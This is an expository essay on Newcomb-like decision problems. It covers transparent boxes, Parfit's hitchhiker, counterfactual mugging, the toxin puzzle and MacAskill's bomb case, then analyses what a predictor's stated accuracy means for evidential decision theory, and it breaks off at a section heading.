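Two-boxing on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, an agent who sees a full box learns that she is using the part of her decision procedure that handles full boxes. When she imagines that part producing the answer "two-box", she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it, so she pictures herself in front of an empty box even while looking at a full one. Their preferred version of FDT compares whole policies instead of single outputs, but they note that this makes no difference in the problems they discuss.

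### The driver in the desert

Many people find it absurd to leave the $1,000 when they can see that the million is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, about which many people have the opposite intuition. A driver finds you dying in the desert. She will take you to the city only if you agree to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when you arrive. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once you are safe in the city, should you pay?

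A CDT agent would refuse to pay, since nothing she does in the city can put her back in the desert. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that she knows this about herself while she is still in the desert. She therefore cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her there. An EDT agent would also refuse, because once she knows that she is in the city, learning that she had paid would only be bad news. The driver therefore leaves her in the desert too.

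If rescue is worth $1,000,000, death is worth $0, and the driver is 99% accurate about who will pay, then a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. Each figure is $1,000 lower than the corresponding figure for the transparent boxes, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right to call the problems equivalent, provided that the person who sees an empty box takes the $1,000. Paying is the better policy even if the driver is much less accurate. If she is right with probability R about payers and refusers alike, paying is better whenever R is above about 0.50025.

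Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people answer Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker differently because they picture the money left behind in the first and death in the desert in the second, where refusing to pay would also betray someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions that depend so much on presentation deserve little trust. But the debt to the driver is a real moral reason to pay, and nobody owes Newcomb's predictor anything, so a person who pays the driver and takes both boxes need not be confused. Yudkowsky's earlier version of the hitchhiker problem, reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, tries to remove that reason by making both people perfectly selfish. The driver in that version is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading facial expressions.

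Detecting lies is also different from forecasting payment. A traveller who honestly expects to pay and changes his mind at the cash machine has told no lie. Yudkowsky and Soares remove this difference by assuming that the agent is clever enough to know what she would do on arrival, so she can promise honestly only if she would in fact pay. Ordinary people know themselves less well, so a driver who judges their sincerity with 99% accuracy might be much worse at predicting whether they will pay.

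Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for one-boxing when you can see the million:

- Given advance notice, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to one-box. If binding yourself is rational, they argue, so is predictably behaving as though you had done it.
- An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold so that she could not see whether the million was there, and a rational agent should not expect information to harm her.
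- Agents who one-box on seeing the million usually do see it, so they end up richer.

Causal decision theorists can answer the first argument by pointing out that binding yourself before the forecast causes the predictor to supply the million, while leaving the $1,000 afterwards only costs you $1,000. It may then be rational to commit to leaving the $1,000, but irrational to leave it without having committed. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this inconsistency over time as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather not call a theory rational if its followers would change how they decide as soon as they could.

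### Paying after a lost toss

When an agent leaves the $1,000 or pays the driver, she has already had her reward. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduces a case in which she has received nothing and never will. Omega, whom you know to be honest, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and, because the coin landed tails, asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had forecast that you would pay on tails. So your payoff on heads depends on Omega's forecast of how you would answer a request it never makes.

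Before the toss, the two policies had these values:

Paying if the coin lands tails: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Refusing if the coin lands tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

This calculation assumes a perfect forecast. If Omega is right with probability R about both payers and refusers, payers average 5,000R − 50 dollars and refusers average 5,000(1 − R) dollars. Paying is still the better policy when R is above 0.505.

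Nesov rules out the obvious ways the payment could benefit you, so paying only leaves you $100 poorer. You heard about the game only after the toss, so you could not have bound yourself by a contract. You will never deal with Omega again. The coin is deterministic, so you can't justify paying by pointing to a parallel branch of the universe where it landed heads.

CDT and EDT both favour keeping the money, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, favours paying. A UDT agent finds the policy with the highest expected payoff under her original probabilities, then follows it in her situation. An FDT agent who reasons here as she does about transparent boxes would pay too.

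*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) examines where the 0.5s in the calculation come from. They are the probabilities of heads and tails before the toss. Now that you know the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100. The $4,950 figure is therefore not enough to show that you should pay. You also need a reason to use probabilities from before you had heard of the game.

A commenter on Nesov's post looked for such a reason in a more ordinary case. A lottery company is selling its last two tickets for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Some readers thought you owe Bob $100, and one pointed out that the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out two differences that weaken the comparison: you have a continuing friendship with Bob, and nothing in the story makes the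 prize depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket.

In a symmetric variant, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if you would have handed over $100 had the coin landed the other way. Someone who would pay in both cases is certain to end up $9,900 ahead, while someone who would refuse in both cases gets nothing. Because the gain from paying doesn't depend on luck, this variant is more persuasive than Nesov's original. But a defender of CDT can still point out that, once the coin has landed, keeping the $100 leaves you $100 better off whatever Omega has forecast.

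The value of a policy also depends on which predictors you might meet. Another commenter imagined No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to people who would have paid. If you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and one of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Refusing is better when *p* exceeds about 0.33.

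One reply was that Omega is standing in front of you and No-mega, which rewards refusal, is not. UDT agents can't simply say this, because they are supposed to choose policies using the probabilities they had before they met anyone. They can say that, even by those probabilities, a being that rewards refusal was no more likely than one that rewards payment, so the two roughly cancel. Yudkowsky replied instead that No-mega's payment depends on exactly what it forecasts, which might be what he would do if he knew about No-mega or what he would do if he didn't. A policy can prescribe different acts in those two situations.

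### Forecasts that no act can check

In counterfactual mugging, your behavior can't show whether a forecast that affected your payoff was correct. Omega's forecast affects your payoff only if the coin lands heads, but it is a forecast of what you would do on tails. If you get nothing on heads, nothing you do can show that you would have paid, because Omega never asks you to. Omega could ask you for $100 the next day, but by then you would know about the game and the $10,000 you had missed, so you would be in a different situation. On tails, everyone can see whether you pay, but no payment depends on whether Omega foresaw it.

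The driver in the desert can check her forecasts only for the travellers she takes to the city, because she never learns whether the ones she leaves behind would have paid. Suppose she meets 100 travellers, rescues 50 of them and receives $1,000 from 49 of those. She would see only one mistake, whether all or none of the 50 she left behind would have paid.

The same asymmetry arises when the boxes are transparent. Your choice tests the forecast only if you see the million. If you see an empty box and take the $1,000 from the other one, that doesn't show what you would have done if you had seen the million.

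Such a forecast can still be true or false, just as a glass that never falls may or may not be fragile. But the reasons for believing it must come from something other than the agent's behaviour in that round, such as knowledge of how the predictor works or of how similar people acted when they did face the situation.

### Intentions and dispositions

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner that you trust completely will determine whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you will then be free to change your mind.

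Tonight you have excellent reasons to intend to drink the toxin, but you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, so it is hard to see how you could form the intention. The contract forbids you to hire a hypnotist, or to sign an agreement giving all your money to a political party you dislike if you fail to drink. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons for acting, so you can no more intend whatever you like than believe whatever you like.

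Kavka mentions Newcomb's problem and imagines you looking for evidence that earlier winners drank, in the hope of convincing yourself that you must drink to get the money. You find that nobody has received the offer before or, in an alternative he mentions, that past winners drank less often than past losers. A record like the second would discredit a predictor who claimed to forecast what people do, but it does not discredit the scanner, which detects what people intend at midnight. The scanner was right about anyone who intended to drink and later decided not to.

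The philosopher David Gauthier, whose work Yudkowsky and Soares list among the forerunners of FDT, argues that once you have sincerely formed the intention to drink, you should choose tomorrow only among the options compatible with it, and so you should drink. If people acted this way, a scanner that detected their intentions would also forecast their acts.

Wapner (2024) considers a fallible lie detector in place of Kavka's perfect scanner. According to the estimates Wapner gives, present methods correctly classify 70% to 80% of true statements and the same share of false ones. Someone who falsely claimed she intended to drink would then have a 20% to 30% chance of passing.

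The desert story was originally about a general disposition rather than a single intention. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert and that the only other driver is a stranger. He offers the stranger a great reward for taking him home, which he can pay only when they arrive. But he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he knows that he is never self-denying (he never does what he believes will be worse for him). He therefore cannot convince the stranger that he will pay. As Adams (1989) summarises the lesson, people are often worse off if they are disposed never to deny themselves.

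A general disposition is harder to evaluate than a policy for one situation. A readiness to make sacrifices might get you out of the desert, but it might also cost you money on many occasions when nobody has forecast what you will do. Its value depends on how often you meet each kind of occasion. A single act also can't show that a predictor misjudged your disposition, since a person who generally keeps promises may still break one.

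### The bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, devised a case in which following the best policy would kill you. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to forecast your choice. She put a bomb in Left if she forecast that you would take Right, and put nothing in it if she forecast that you would take Left. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion forecasts. In a note, she explains that she forecast Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

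She forecast that you would take Right, and nothing so far shows that she was wrong. Taking Left would make you her one error in a trillion trillion. MacAskill argues that FDT nevertheless favours taking Left, while CDT and EDT favour taking Right.

The argument for Left starts from policies:

1. The predictor forecast what you would do on seeing this bomb and reading this note, by running a simulation of your reasoning.
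2. If your policy is to take Left even then, she will almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty. You then keep your $100, at a risk of one in a trillion trillion of burning to death.
3. If your policy is to take Right, you will almost certainly pay $100.
4. It is better to run so small a risk than to pay $100.
5. In every situation you should do what the best policy prescribes, however unlikely that situation was.

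Therefore, you should take Left.

The argument for Right starts from what you know:

1. The bomb is in Left.
2. Nothing you do now can have kept it out.
3. If you take Left you will burn to death, and if you take Right you will lose $100.
4. When you are certain what each act would bring about, you should choose the act with the best outcome. MacAskill calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs.

Therefore, you should take Right.

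If you accept the stated error rate, it is hard to deny that taking Left is the better policy. You would have to value your life at more than $100 × 10²⁴ before the risk outweighed the saving. But the argument depends on an extremely small error rate. If you value your life at $10 million, Left stops being the better policy once the error rate rises above about one in 100,000. Someone who sees the bomb and still feels inclined to take Left has reason to suspect that the true rate is much higher than stated.

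Defenders of Left and Right can agree that taking Left would have been the better policy to have before the forecast, and that someone who takes Left in front of the bomb will die. They disagree about whether an act is rational because it belongs to the best policy or because it is best given what the agent knows when acting.

Defenders of FDT stress how rarely its followers would see a bomb. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) points out that people with a policy of taking Left keep both their lives and their money in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. It quotes a commenter who compares MacAskill's objection to pointing at people whose plane crashed. The comparison supports adopting the policy, but it gives less support to taking Left once you see the bomb, because you then know what will happen, while the passengers did not know that their plane would crash.

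*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT's verdict by appeal to subjunctive dependence, which leads an FDT agent who imagines choosing Left to also imagine an empty box. This defense won't persuade anyone who thinks you shouldn't reason about an empty box when you can see a bomb.

Abram Demski, a researcher who replied under MacAskill's essay, defends the policy view. He thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should also specify clearly how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across all the situations this process could produce. In Bomb, the process nearly always gives people who would take Left an empty box, so Demski concludes that taking Left is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem.

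MacAskill objects to judging choices by earlier probabilities. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities avocado was the better choice, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what you learn. "Choose whichever you turn out to like" beats "choose avocado" even by the earlier probabilities. In ordinary cases, the best policy is therefore to make the choice that looks best given your new information. That is not the best policy in problems like Bomb, where what you would do in one situation affects which situation you are likely to meet.

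MacAskill also distinguishes between judging acts and judging agents. He thinks a causal decision theorist can judge both by expected payoff, and can say that an irrational act sometimes comes from a disposition that it was rational to have. On this view, you might have good reason before the forecast to become someone who takes Left, and still act irrationally by taking it in front of the bomb. MacAskill adds that the best disposition depends on the world, since nobody would want their child to become an FDT agent if people burned FDT agents at the stake.

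The verdict also depends on whether the simulated version of you saw a bomb, which, as a commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out, he leaves open. If it did not, the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing Left empty. The best policy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb, since your choice on seeing a bomb doesn't affect the forecast. UDT and CDT therefore both favour taking Right when you see the bomb, and they no longer conflict.

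If the simulated version did see a bomb, you cannot tell from what you see whether you are the real person or the simulation. The commenter imagines someone who cares only about herself and thinks that, if she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she makes either choice. If she is the real person, taking Left will kill her. So she takes Right. A UDT agent cannot have such preferences, because UDT ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Before she looked in the box, the selfish person would have wanted to commit to taking Left. She did not commit, and now that she sees the bomb, she has no selfish reason to act as though she had.

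## What it means to call a predictor accurate

The predictor in the bomb case had made one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts, counted across everyone she ever made a forecast about. She would have the same error rate if she had forecast Right for all of them and only one person had ever taken Left. MacAskill's story rules this out by saying that she simulated you, but the error rate alone does not. Percentages in Newcomb's problem are ambiguous in the same way, because "90% accurate" can describe several relations between forecasts and choices, and EDT needs a particular one.

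### Three measures

Suppose that 1,000 people play. Fifty of them one-box, 950 two-box, and the predictor is right about 90% of each group.

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Two-boxers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Overall accuracy is the share of all forecasts that turn out right. Here it is (45 + 855)/1,000, or 90%.

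Accuracy by choice is the probability that the forecast is right given what the player does, and you find it by reading along the rows. In this population, the accuracy for one-boxers (R₁) is 45/50 and the accuracy for two-boxers (R₂) is 855/950, so both are 90%.

Reading down the columns gives the probability of each choice conditional on the forecast. Of the 140 players predicted to one-box, only 45 did (32%). Of the 860 predicted to two-box, 855 did (99.4%).

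It may seem odd that a predictor who is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers should be wrong in two thirds of its one-box forecasts. The reason is that two-boxers outnumber one-boxers by 19 to 1. A tenth of the two-boxers is 95 people, which is more than all the one-boxers put together. Doctors meet the same effect when they screen for a rare disease, since even with a good test most positive results can be false alarms. If *q* is the proportion of players who one-box, Bayes' rule gives

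P(one-boxes | forecast of one-boxing) = *q*R₁ / (*q*R₁ + (1 − *q*)(1 − R₂))

Suppose a predictor correctly identifies 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. If 5% of players one-box (*q* = 0.05), its one-box forecasts are right 32% of the time (0.045/0.14). If half the players one-boxed, those forecasts would be right 90% of the time.

Which measure you need depends on what you already know. A stagehand who has seen the million go into the opaque box and wants to bet on the player's choice needs the probability of that choice given the forecast. In this population, he should bet on two-boxing. The player doesn't know the forecast but can suppose each choice in turn, so EDT's calculation requires accuracy by choice, the probability of a correct forecast given what she chooses. If she used the stagehand's 32% instead of 90%, she would value one-boxing at about $321,000 instead of $900,000.

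Overall accuracy is an average of the two accuracies by choice, weighted by how many people make each choice:

Overall accuracy = *q*R₁ + (1 − *q*)R₂

When R₁ and R₂ are equal, the average is the same for every *q*, so "90% accurate" causes no confusion in a paper that assumes equal accuracies. When the accuracies differ and nearly everyone makes the same choice, readers can learn almost nothing from the overall figure about the predictor's accuracy on the few who choose differently.

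### A predictor that always says "two boxes"

A second predictor forecasts two-boxing for all of the same 1,000 players without looking at them. It is right 950 times, so its overall accuracy is 95%, five percentage points higher than the first predictor's. It is right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, and it never puts a million in anybody's box.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker once thought that the predictor in Newcomb's problem might forecast two-boxing every time. In a 2018 essay quoted by Neal, he recalls that when he first heard the problem, two-boxing seemed so obviously right that he thought almost everyone would do it. That forecast would then be right about 90% of the time, so the predictor's success did not puzzle him.

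Stalnaker adds that he was mistaken about the facts. Jack Spencer's review of the volume containing Stalnaker's essay cites an earlier survey by Bourget and Chalmers, in which about 60% of the professional philosophers who took a side were two-boxers. A predictor that always predicted two-boxing would have been correct for about 60% of those philosophers, about 35% of the participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment, and about 29% of Gardner's correspondents who preferred one choice or the other. In every group, its accuracy would have been 100% for two-boxers and 0% for one-boxers.

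If almost everyone in a population two-boxes, a predictor with no skill can be right almost every time by always predicting two-boxing. Someone who knew only its overall accuracy could not tell it from a skilled predictor.

### What EDT requires

The sums in the standard problem used one number, R, for both choices. With separate accuracies they become

V(one-box) = R₁ × $1,000,000

V(two-box) = $1,000 + (1 − R₂) × $1,000,000

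Two-boxers find the million only when the forecast about them is wrong, which has probability 1 − R₂. One-boxing has the higher value when

R₁ × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R₂) × 1,000,000

Dividing by a million and moving R₂ to the left gives

R₁ + R₂ > 1.001

If the accuracies are equal, the threshold is 0.5005. R₁ + R₂ − 1 is also the difference D, which measured the link between your choice and the forecast when the target was another agent. Statisticians call it Youden's index when they assess medical tests.

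For the predictor that is right about 90% of each group, R₁ + R₂ is 1.8, so EDT favours one-boxing, as it did in the standard problem with R at 0.9. For the predictor that always predicts "two boxes", the sum is 0 + 1 = 1. One-boxing is then worth nothing and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so an EDT agent who knows these figures takes both boxes. The sum is also 1 for a predictor that always predicts "one box" or tosses a coin. It is exactly 1 whenever the forecasts are statistically independent of the choices, however high the overall accuracy.

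FDT recommends two-boxing when the predictor always predicts "two boxes", because changing your decision procedure wouldn't change the forecast. CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the predictor's accuracies are.

The extra 0.001 is the small prize divided by the large one, so it changes with the stakes. Shafir and Tversky offered 20 points in one box and either 250 or nothing in the other, which makes the condition R₁ + R₂ > 1.08. They gave the supposed program's record separately for each choice, with R₁ at 0.92 and R₂ at 0.83, so their participants could calculate that one-boxing was worth 230 points on average and two-boxing 62.5.

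An overall figure would not have let them do this. The predictors in the next table all make 950 correct forecasts about 1,000 people.

| One-boxers in the population | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | R₁ + R₂ | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 1.900 | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 50 | 50 of 50 | 900 of 950 | 1.947 | $1,000,000 | $53,632 |
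| 50 | 0 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 1.000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 10 | 0 of 10 | 950 of 990 | 0.960 | $0 | $41,404 |

In the bottom row, the only people who find a million are 40 two-boxers whom the predictor misclassified as one-boxers. So one-boxing there is evidence that the opaque box is empty, even though 95% of the forecasts are right.

If you know how many people make each choice, overall accuracy can still be enough to show that a predictor satisfies EDT's condition. A given number of mistakes lowers R₁ + R₂ the most when they are all about people in the smaller group. So if the number of mistakes is less than 99.9% of the size of that group, the sum must exceed 1.001. With 50 one-boxers as the smaller group, for example, 49 mistakes would leave the sum at 1.02 or more. A predictor can fail this test and still satisfy EDT's condition. The one that was right about 90% of each group made 100 mistakes,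 twice the number of one-boxers.

A predictor that tries to be right as often as possible can even make forecasts that are useless to an EDT agent. In an example from Neal, a predictor can sort 1,000 people into two categories but can't tell people within a category apart. The larger category contains 900 two-boxers, and the smaller contains 40 one-boxers and 60 two-boxers. If the predictor always guesses two-boxing, which is its best guess about any individual, it will be right 960 times but wrong about every one-boxer. If it instead forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category, it will be right only 940 times, but it will be right about all 40 one-boxers and 900 of the 960 two-boxers. This raises R₁ + R₂ from 1 to about 1.94.

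Neal wants the predictor to be equally accurate on one-boxers and two-boxers, as the usual version of the problem assumes. This predictor can achieve that by forecasting one-boxing for a random 94% or so of the smaller category and two-boxing for everyone else. It is then right about 94% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers, but it usually forecasts one-boxing for people in the smaller category, even though most of them two-box.

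### Is the problem fully specified?

Many statements of Newcomb's problem don't specify which measure of accuracy they mean. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks readers to believe that the Being's forecast about them will "almost certainly" be correct. This is a single probability rather than separate ones for one-boxing and two-boxing. A reader who is almost certain that she will two-box could believe it of a Being that always predicts two-boxing. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a shorter version that mentions only "a highly accurate predictor". In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky describes a record that covers one-boxers and two-boxers separately and contains no mistakes about either, but he doesn't say how many of the 100 players made each choice.

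As Neal summarises it, Isaac Levi's *Newcomb's Many Problems* (1975) argues that Newcomb's problem as stated has no determinate solution. Levi takes "highly accurate" to mean that the overall probability of a correct forecast is close to 1. If far more people make one choice than the other, this can be true even when the predictor is often wrong about people who make the rarer choice. EDT needs the probability of a correct forecast given each choice, which the overall probability doesn't determine.

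Neal replies that it is natural to require the predictor to be right with probability R about one-boxers and about two-boxers alike. The requirement then concerns the predictor's skill, and the numbers of one-boxers and two-boxers no longer matter. This settles the problem by adding a condition, so it concedes Levi's point about the wording. Most authors probably had this condition in mind, since they use R in both of EDT's sums. The condition is stronger than EDT needs, and Neal doesn't insist on exact equality. He notes that James Joyce allows the accuracies to differ, and he treats the gap between 92% and 83% in Shafir and Tversky's experiment as minor.

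Wolpert and Benford have a more radical complaint. They think that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. There are two ways to break down the probability of a particular choice together with a particular forecast:

P(choice and forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice and forecast) = P(choice | forecast) × P(forecast)

Both equations hold for any pair of events. Wolpert and Benford turn them into two games by specifying which terms you control and which the predictor controls. In the game they ascribe to one-boxers, the predictor sets P(forecast | choice), which is accuracy by choice, and you set only the probability of each choice. If the predictor is accurate enough, your best strategy is to one-box with certainty.

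In the game ascribed to two-boxers, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and you set P(choice | forecast). You don't know the forecast, so your choice probabilities must be the same for every forecast. You can't change the chance that the box is full, so your best strategy is to two-box with certainty.

Wolpert and Benford prove that the two games are incompatible, because if the predictor has complete control over its accuracy for each choice, you can't also have complete freedom to choose independently of the forecast. For example, if you two-box with probability 3/4 regardless of the forecast, the predictor's accuracy rates for the two choices, R₁ and R₂, sum to 1, so it can't be right 90% of the time about both. More generally, if a predictor is equally accurate about both choices and does better than chance, your choice can be independent of the forecast only if you are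 certain what you will do.

The two games conflict at any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation of perfect prediction a "red herring" and say that accuracy is irrelevant. They have shown that it is irrelevant to whether the games conflict, but it still affects the best strategy within the one-boxers' game. At an accuracy R of 0.5004, for example, you would do slightly better by two-boxing. They conclude that Newcomb's question is not "properly posed" until someone says which game you are playing, after which it has a single correct answer.

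To bring out the difference, they imagine that the predictor makes its "forecast" after the player chooses, perhaps with evidence of what she did. Their mathematics doesn't depend on the order of events. In this version, the one-boxer worries that the predictor can observe her choice, while the two-boxer has to assume she can hide it so well that the predictor can only guess.

Neal replies that the second game removes the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. A causal decision theorist can accept that the forecast depends probabilistically on her choice, because CDT requires only that the forecast not depend causally on it.

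This reply seems right about the two-boxers in the philosophical literature. They think the probability of the forecast given the choice is the wrong one to use when comparing options, not that they have hidden their choices from the predictor. Fixing R₁ and R₂ answers Levi, but it doesn't settle which probability to use.

### How high must accuracy be?

Nozick thought that Newcomb's problem needs a predictor far more accurate than EDT's threshold requires. According to Neal, he presumed that if the predictor had only a 0.6 probability of being right, "each of us would choose to take what is in both boxes". He called it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right.

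Neal thinks that Nozick was mistaken about how people would choose, and that many would take one box at an accuracy of 0.6. If 0.6 is the accuracy for each choice, EDT also recommends one-boxing, which is worth $600,000 against $401,000 for two-boxing. But if it is the overall accuracy, a predictor could reach it by always predicting "two boxes" for the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's earlier survey, and EDT would then recommend two-boxing. So whether an evidential decision theorist should agree with Nozick about this case depends on which accuracy is meant.

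Later authors have mostly used figures higher than 0.6 but far short of certainty. Neal lists Frank Arntzenius, Dmitri Gallow and Arif Ahmed as using 90%, which Ahmed describes as "highly accurate". Ahmed and Huw Price use 95% when they argue that one-boxing has a better average return than two-boxing. Neal points out that their argument would apply equally at 51%, where one-boxing averages $510,000 and two-boxing averages $491,000.

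Under EDT, raising the predictor's accuracy for each choice from 0.6 to 0.95 increases the advantage of one-boxing from $199,000 to $899,000, but EDT recommends one-boxing at both accuracies. CDT recommends two-boxing throughout. If people switched from two boxes to one somewhere in that range, neither formula would explain why. Shafir and Tversky's result cannot show whether they do, because the experiment offered only accuracies of 92% and 83%, with about a dollar at stake.

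A high accuracy figure is useful when it is unclear which measure an author means. Suppose 40% of a population one-boxes and the predictor is right 90% of the time overall. Even if every mistake is about a one-boxer, it still predicts 75% of one-boxers and all two-boxers correctly, so R₁ + R₂ is 1.75. Any other distribution of the mistakes gives a higher sum. At 60% overall accuracy, the same worst case gives a sum of exactly 1.

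Neal adds that near-perfect accuracy makes it easier to believe that the accuracy rate applies to you in particular. But he prefers to discuss modest accuracies, because he wants to learn something from the problem about practical decisions. He sets perfect prediction aside because he doubts that anyone could be certain of facing a perfect predictor.

The advertised accuracy of such a predictor may also affect what people choose, which would complicate any attempt to build one. If players heard that a predictor was right 70% of the time, their choices might change so that it was right only 65% of the time. If the organisers then announced 65%, its accuracy might fall to 60%, and so on down to 50%. Neal thinks this is possible but unlikely. People who believe the predictor is less accurate may well two-box more often, but he sees little reason to think they would become harder to predict.

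A predictor that always predicted two-boxing would be especially likely to lose accuracy once players knew its record. Suppose learning of its 95% record led half of the next 1,000 players to one-box. It would be wrong about all 500 of them, and its accuracy across the 1,000 would be 50%.

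## What success with other people tells you about your own case

Suppose a predictor has been right about 70% of past one-boxers and 70% of past two-boxers. These figures cover each choice separately, but they still describe other people. You haven't chosen yet, and you know many things about yourself that were true of few or none of them. Whether you should be 70% confident in the predictor's forecast about you depends on how it works and on what you know.

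### From a frequency to your own probability

Neal distinguishes an outside observer's probability, Pr_o, from your own, Pr_s. Pr_o rests on objective information, such as how often past forecasts were right, and the observer can get R from that record. Pr_s is your credence, meaning your degree of belief as the person choosing. EDT uses Pr_s because it is a theory of what you should do given everything you believe.

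Neal therefore makes it a condition of Newcomb's problem, labelled (k), that the two agree. Let C be the event that the forecast about you is right, and let B be everything you know that could bear on it. Then

Pr_s(C | you one-box, and B) = Pr_s(C | you two-box, and B) = R

B includes the rules of the game and the value of R. It may also include the facts that you live in Paris, have a headache, hated your decision theory course and have just remembered one of Nozick's arguments. Once you suppose you will make a particular choice, nothing in B should move your credence in the forecast away from R. Neal allows a small margin on either side, since nobody could know R exactly.

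Private facts can still be evidence about the opaque box. If you feel drawn to one-boxing, you may think you are more likely to one-box, and so that the box is more likely to be full. Condition (k) requires only that, given that you one-box, the feeling leaves the chance of a correct forecast at R.

Neal compares his condition (k) with remarks by two other philosophers. Ellery Eells distinguished "Type-A" beliefs, about a player picked at random, from "Type-B" beliefs, about the particular person who is deciding, and held that Type-B beliefs are the relevant ones for a decision. (k) requires the Type-B probability of a correct forecast, given each choice, to equal the Type-A probability. Arif Ahmed claims that anyone who faces the problem has "no evidence that relevantly distinguishes him now" from everyone else who ever faces it. If he is right, (k) follows, because such a player has only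 the record to go on. But Ahmed's claim is a stipulation about an imaginary case, and a real player would have to check whether it was true of her.

Nozick said that many of the earlier players are similar to you, but not in what respect. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* offers only Omega's 100 correct forecasts about strangers as evidence of its accuracy. Suppose that a fraction *h* of people are unpredictable, and that Omega is right about them half the time and about everyone else always. If the 100 players were a random sample, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *h*/2)¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.6% if *h* is 10% and about 37% if *h* is 2%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a large unpredictable minority but very weak evidence against a small one, and you might suspect that you belong to a small one. That suspicion alone would not change EDT's advice, because the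 accuracy threshold for one-boxing is only 0.5005.

### A predictor that uses categories

Neal tests condition (k) on his predictor that sorts people into categories. Three numbers describe category *i*:

- *w*ᵢ is the category's share of the population.
- *q*ᵢ is the proportion of its members who one-box.
- *p*ᵢ is the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member.

The accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers are then

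R₁ = Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

R₂ = Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *q*ᵢ)*w*ᵢ / Σ (1 − *q*ᵢ)*w*ᵢ

One of Neal's examples divides people into two categories. The first contains 80% of people, of whom 5% one-box, and the second contains the other 20%, of whom 55% one-box. For 1,000 people, the numbers are as follows.

| | People | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Category 2 | 200 | 110 | 90 |
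| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%). To make the two accuracies equal, it has to forecast one-boxing for some randomly chosen people in Category 1. It is then right about a few of the 40 one-boxers there but wrong about many more of the 760 two-boxers. Both accuracies are 0.770 when it forecasts one-boxing for 13.9% of Category 1 and everyone in Category 2, and this is the highest equal accuracy these categories allow. R₁ + R₂ is then 1.54, so EDT favours one-boxing for any player whose credences match the record.

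Narrower categories would improve the predictor's accuracy, because one choice is more likely to predominate in each. Four yes-or-no facts about a person make 16 categories, but twenty make more than a million. That is too many to estimate each rate by counting, so the predictor would need a statistical model of how the facts combine. Neal thinks it "pretty much certain" that ordinary biographical facts and crude brain measurements would give an accuracy well above 0.5005, since nearly every other behavioural trait varies between groups. He finds it harder to ensure that players should apply that accuracy to themselves.

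### Knowing your own category

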